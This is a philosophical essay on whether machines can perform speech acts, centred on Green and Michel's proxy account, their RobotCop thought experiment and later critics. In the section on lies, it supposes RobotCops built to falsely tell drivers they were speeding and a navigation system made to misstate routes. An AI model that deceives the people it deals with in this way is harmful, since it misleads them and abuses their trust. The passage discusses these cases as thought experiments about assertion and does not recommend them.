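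Mathematicians have at least once credited an author whom nobody could hold responsible for the work. In 2011 someone posted a proof on the internet forum 4chan about superpermutations, which are strings that contain every ordering of a set of symbols. Mathematicians noticed it years later, and in 2018 three of them wrote it up and listed "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as the first author. They gave credit for the idea without knowing whom they were crediting, which is closer to Duede and Friedman's view. Pennock could reply that the poster was a person and that the three mathematicians vouched for the proof.

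Responsibility and discovery are different tests. The head of a laboratory can take responsibility for a paper without having had any of its ideas, whereas 6.2 Astra had the main ideas of a paper but cannot take responsibility for it. If being a scientist is about discovery, as Michel's criterion suggests, the model has a serious claim to at least part of the role, but it has no such claim if being a scientist also requires taking responsibility.

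The Oxford mathematician András Juhász cares less about whether discoveries come from humans, AI or both together. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he admits that he, like many of his colleagues, fears for his job, but he thinks people often confuse that fear with the aim of research, which he believes is to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no point in preserving unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

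## The paper with Mitchell Green on what machines might mean

Michel's co-author Mitchell Green is a philosopher of language at the University of Connecticut, where Michel was a visiting scholar in 2018. Green is editor-in-chief of *Philosophia* and wrote the entry on speech acts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He also contributed a chapter to *Making Scientific Discoveries*.

In *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), Green and Michel argue that machines can perform speech acts under certain conditions. They submitted the paper to the journal *Minds and Machines* in January 2021, and it appeared in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. They don't explain how they came to work together. They note in a correction that the paper belongs to a special issue on artificial speakers, which may have been the occasion. They later edited *William Lycan on Mind, Meaning, and Method* (2025)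 and wrote its introduction together. Michel's chapter in the book is about discoveries and general terms.

Green and Michel give two reasons for asking whether an artificial speaker, a machine that produces sentences in a human language, can perform speech acts. First, conversations consist of speech acts, so a machine that performs them comes closer to conversing in the full sense. Second, some speech acts have moral consequences. A person who makes a promise she has no plan to keep deserves blame. If a machine could recognise a promise, people might be able to make promises to it and then owe it something, yet most people feel that machines don't have the standing to be owed anything.

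### Signals, intentions and objectives

Green and Michel begin with signals, which in biology are traits or behaviours designed to convey information. This design can come from natural selection. The bright skin of an Amazonian tree frog signals that the frog is toxic. A mutant frog that is bright but harmless still signals toxicity, so a signal can be false.

Engineers also design machines to signal, and some of these machines use sentences, which Green and Michel call verbal signaling. They treat a sentence's content as the set of possible situations in which it is true. If engineers design a system to convey what its sentences encode, and it produces "The road is icy", it signals that the actual situation is one in which the road is icy.

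A speech act requires more, and the usual account of this further requirement goes back to Paul Grice. In 1957 Grice distinguished what a speaker means from what her words mean in the language. Suppose someone secretly leaves Adam's handkerchief at the scene of a crime so that the police will suspect him. She intends to make the police believe something, but she doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, because her plan works only if they don't notice that intention. For Grice, a speaker who means something intends to produce an effect in the hearer, and also intends the hearer's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. Green and Michel call this a reflexive-communicative intention.

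In 1964 Peter Strawson used Grice's idea to explain many of J. L. Austin's speech acts. Some, such as pronouncing a couple married, need a convention beyond the meanings of the words. Others, such as asserting, need no such convention, and Strawson explained these by the speaker's intentions. In 1971 David Armstrong argued that the speaker needs only an objective, not an intention. A speaker can have an objective even if she has little confidence of achieving it. A weak chess player facing a champion can have winning as her objective, though it would be odd to say that she intends to win.

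Replacing intentions with objectives makes it easier to argue that machines can mean things, because some intentions seem to involve consciousness. If a woman intends to visit her sister next summer but has done nothing about it yet, the only signs of her intention may be mental images, inner speech and impulses. Having an objective doesn't suggest consciousness in this way.

Green and Michel also see no reason why the different kinds of mental state must occur together. A being could have beliefs and objectives without emotions or experiences. When they introduce experiences, they cite Michel's doctoral thesis. They don't have to explain experience in the paper, because they think a machine can tell someone that a flower is a rose without smelling anything.

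It does need more than a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner has a goal, since it keeps adjusting what it does until it has cleaned the floor, but one can explain this without crediting it with mental representations. Green and Michel would credit a machine with the belief that a marble is in a bowl if it met four conditions:

- It has a representation in the form of a proposition, "The marble is in the bowl."
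- It treats that representation as matching how things are.
- It is complex and perceptive enough to have the concepts involved, so that it can tell marbles from dice and kumquats.
- It can draw inferences, for example that the marble is not in the cup.

The conditions for an objective are parallel, except that the representation has a form such as "Put the marble in the bowl", and the machine treats it as specifying how to change the world. People are justified in attributing such states to a machine if the best explanation of its behaviour requires them.

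### The tax letter from Missouri

Even a machine with objectives may not have the complicated kind that Grice's account would require, which are about how a hearer will recognise its objectives. To get round this, Green and Michel turn to proxy speech acts, in which one party speaks for another, the principal. When a spokeswoman says that the city council approves the money for a new bus station, the council is doing the approving, even if she voted against it.

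Their main example is a letter from the Missouri Department of Revenue to a taxpayer who paid $1,234 but owed $1,432. The official who writes it asks her for the remaining $198 and warns that the state will add 10 per cent if she doesn't pay by 30 June. The tax law already commits the state to demanding what each person owes, and the official turns this general commitment into a particular demand by writing the letter.

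The official presumably has some objective in writing to the taxpayer, but Green and Michel doubt that he needs a reflexive one. They think it is enough that he has the authority to write and stays within the state's commitments. They point out that the taxpayer will feel she has been told that she underpaid and warned to pay soon. They add that an official who manipulated the figures would have lied on the state's behalf.

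The state is committed to demanding what people owe, so the lying official's demand for money they don't owe falls outside its commitments. Green and Michel therefore need another reason to count his false letter as a speech act on the state's behalf.

### Traffic I and RobotCop

Green and Michel next imagine that a German municipality replaces its officials with machines. The first system, Traffic I, uses roadside cameras and posts letters to speeding drivers. One driver receives a letter stating that he was travelling at 100 km/h where the limit was 80 and must pay €50. Traffic I verbally signals that he owes the money, but Green and Michel doubt that it asserts this, because, like an automated supermarket till, it has only goals.

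The municipality then switches to RobotCops, which patrol the hard shoulder of a motorway. They measure speeds, receive storm warnings, and use ten years of traffic statistics to predict where accidents are likely. When one catches a speeding driver, it alerts another, which stops him and asks about the circumstances. Depending on his answers, it can let him off with a warning or fine him up to €20.

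People explain a human police officer's actions by her beliefs and desires. Green and Michel argue that the same kind of explanation is legitimate for a RobotCop whose behaviour on the job is about as sophisticated. In their view, the robot needs only objectives rather than desires, because it speaks for the police department.

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some machines verbally signal as proxies for a principal, and what they signal falls within the principal's commitments.
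2. A machine that does this performs a speech act, and it does so with communicative objectives but without reflexive ones.
3. So some machines perform speech acts in this way.

"Some machines" here means machines that are technologically possible. Green and Michel did not know of any that engineers had built.

The second premise conflicts with what Green and Michel say about Traffic I. They support the first premise with Traffic I, which signals for the municipality and within its commitments. The second premise then implies that Traffic I performs speech acts and has communicative objectives. But they have just said that it has no objectives, which was their reason for doubting that it asserts anything.

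The simplest repair is to restrict the second premise to machines that have objectives and to support the first with RobotCop. The conclusion still follows, but the argument then depends entirely on whether a RobotCop would meet the four conditions. Green and Michel say that it would, but they don't go through the conditions one by one.

Traffic I may instead be closer to another case in the paper. Before the 2020 American election, someone asserts that Joe Biden will tackle the pandemic if he wins. She has not asserted that he will tackle it, but once he wins she is committed to that claim. Similarly, the municipality may have committed itself in advance to fining anyone who speeds, so the driver can owe €50 even if nobody has asserted that he does. Traffic I lets drivers know when this commitment applies to them.

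In a footnote, Green and Michel connect the paper to Michel's other work. They argue that a speaker can perform a speech act without reflexive-communicative intentions, and they expect this result to have far-reaching consequences. They mention the role of declarative speech acts in scientific discovery and cite his papers on species, machine scientists and discovery in general, but don't work out the consequences. One might be that a machine acting as a museum's proxy could name an anglerfish. The museum would then have named the fish, so the machine would have taken part in the discovery without replacing the people who accept it.

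### Conventions, lies and apologies

Some speech acts require very little of the speaker. Green and Michel mention the Sunni practice of triple talaq, in which a husband divorces his wife by saying "talaq" three times in front of her, whatever he intends. A sceptic could say that RobotCops' speech acts are no more impressive, since they rely only on convention and the authority the police have given them. Green and Michel agree that a principal can appoint almost anything to perform a conventional act, but they reply that RobotCops also assert and warn, and that neither depends on such conventions.

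Another objection is that machines can't assert because they can't lie. On this view, anything that can assert can also lie, but lying is immoral and machines are not open to moral judgement. Green and Michel accept that a RobotCop could lie. They imagine RobotCops that respond to drivers who deny speeding by replying, a quarter of the time, that their radar registered 10 km/h over the limit, whether or not they believe it. The example was inspired by Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests.

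The philosopher Philip Nickel, from whom Michel and Green take the idea of machines as proxies, imagines a similar case in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013). A coffee retailer pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops.

Green and Michel deny that all possible lies are immoral, because a community could practise assertion without a moral rule against lying, just as there could be traffic without traffic laws. If the objector claims only that all actual lies are immoral, they reply that this doesn't apply to RobotCops, which don't exist. That reply would fail once somebody built one, but the point about rules would still hold.

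Michel and Green are less optimistic about apologies. A sincere apology requires feeling regret, so a machine without experiences can apologise only insincerely. But an insincere promise is still a promise, so this alone doesn't show that such a machine can't apologise.

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots cannot genuinely apologize, because an apology requires attitudes about oneself and a moral agent who can credibly commit to doing better. They give the example of a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost him $130, and got the reply "I'm really sorry to hear that."

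### Critics of the proxy account

Most later critics focus on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which Green and Michel did not discuss. Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that these models cannot act at all because they have no intentions, and he extended the point to RobotCop. He thinks a RobotCop can only malfunction, whereas a police officer can either misread a number plate or write down the wrong number on purpose.

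Gubelmann requires a goal that the machine has set for itself. The lying RobotCops don't meet this requirement because their designers made them lie, so they aren't a counterexample, though they may look like one. Green and Michel's conditions concern how a machine uses a representation, regardless of where it came from. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an objective has to originate with the machine, and a more sophisticated RobotCop wouldn't settle that.

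Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that to assert, a speaker must also be open to sanctions from those it deals with, and that current language models are not. Green answered an earlier version of their paper in a talk, *Can a robot perform a speech act?* (2023). In the abstract, he promises to accommodate their objection with "a modest clarification" but doesn't say what it is. One possible clarification is that the sanctions could fall on the principal, since a police department's reputation could suffer if its robots kept making false accusations.

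Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that an ordinary chatbot has no clear principal, someone it speaks for. In an example of Nickel's, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and he is the one asking for it. When a student asks a chatbot for the capital of Chad, nobody seems to be making a claim through the chatbot. Williams and Bayne allow that a police department is a better candidate for a principal. But then Green and Michel's account covers only machines that speak for someone who endorses their output in advance. This limits the account but doesn't refute it, because Green and Michel offer only sufficient conditions and leave open that machines may perform speech acts in other ways.

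Williams and Bayne take a further objection from Butlin and Viebahn, and it also applies to RobotCop. Someone who reads out another person's script is a conduit and asserts nothing herself. A proxy who chooses her own words does assert something, but to do so she needs the understanding and mental states that proxies were supposed to make unnecessary.

Green and Michel can accept most of this, since they argue that a RobotCop has beliefs and objectives. As a proxy, it just doesn't need reflexive ones. That point is still useful against the argument in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), which rests on the claim that LLMs can't understand other minds.

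Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots proto-asserters. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is on her way to asserting, and they see no need for a sharp boundary. Green and Michel had already criticised Nickel for answering in terms of degrees, because they consider promising and asserting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". The toddler example makes that view harder to defend. But degrees are also hard to apply when a speech act creates an obligation, because the driver either has to pay the €20 or doesn't.

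### What a machine's principal owes the listener

Guido Löhr, a philosopher in Amsterdam, argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025) that proxies can leave nobody answerable to the listener. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that takes about a year to learn its owner's needs. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Löhr thinks it makes no sense to hold Amazon responsible for this mistake, because the device isn't defective and Amazon warned her that it would make mistakes while it learned.

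If Alexa had agreed to turn on the oven and then failed to, somebody should owe the user an explanation. Promises and assertions create obligations to particular people, but Löhr finds no human or company that has these obligations when a chatbot does the talking. People must either broaden their notion of responsibility to include the chatbot or conclude that it doesn't really speak. Löhr prefers the first option.

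Löhr quotes Green and Michel as holding that designers and companies bear ultimate responsibility for what such machines say, but in the quoted passage Green and Michel are summarizing Nickel. They credit him with the idea of proxies, but in their conclusion they also leave room for judging the machine itself morally.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany has since considered a chatbot with a clear principal. In a case about a medical practice's website, it held that a company can be liable for its chatbot's misrepresentations to consumers. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the judges rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) dates the case to 12 May 2026 and notes that the decision was not yet final in June.

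The ruling fits the proxy account well. It doesn't settle Löhr's point, because a consumer association brought the case to stop the practice's conduct, and what the practice owed a particular patient who had believed the chatbot is a separate question.

Löhr, Michel and Green are editing the "Language and AI" issue of the journal *Philosophy of AI*. In the call for papers, they ask whether chatbots perform speech acts and, if not, whether better technology could change that. The deadline was 1 March 2025, and the University of Bonn page lists the issue as forthcoming.

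Green is more cautious about language models in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. He stays agnostic about whether they perform speech acts and argues only that they perform phatic acts, Austin's term for uttering words as words of a language and in keeping with its grammar. He thanks Michel for comments on a draft.

Someone who knows which word in the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" is the noun and which is the verb can perform a phatic act with it, even if she doesn't know what it means. The sentence still means that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the same pattern would not form words. So on Green's view, a chatbot's sentences have their usual meaning even if the chatbot means nothing by them.

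### Agents that write and buy for their users

An AI agent that can send email and make purchases through its user's accounts has the clear principal that Williams and Bayne found missing in ordinary chatbots, because it acts for its user when, for example, it orders shoes.

It is also natural to explain its behaviour by an objective. If it tries one shop after another, the obvious explanation is that it is looking for the right size. Williams and Bayne describe experiments in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns in two language models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. This suggests that a model can treat a representation as matching how things are, which is one of Green and Michel's conditions for belief.

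The requirement about commitments is harder to meet. The official in Missouri applied an existing tax law, but an agent that buys shoes creates a debt that its user didn't have before. If she asked for that pair at that price, she had arguably already committed herself. If she only asked for something to wear to a wedding, she has given the agent authority but has not yet made a commitment for it to carry out. The order may still be a speech act, but Green and Michel's argument doesn't show that it is.

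In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Chris Cousens asks whether an emailed job offer is really an offer, now that a language model may have written it. He wants to keep the ordinary practice of treating such messages as offers. He suggests that an utterance counts as an offer because of what it contributes to the "conversational score", roughly a running record of the conversation, and not because of what the speaker intended. If he is right, the applicant can accept the job without first finding out whether whatever wrote the email had objectives.
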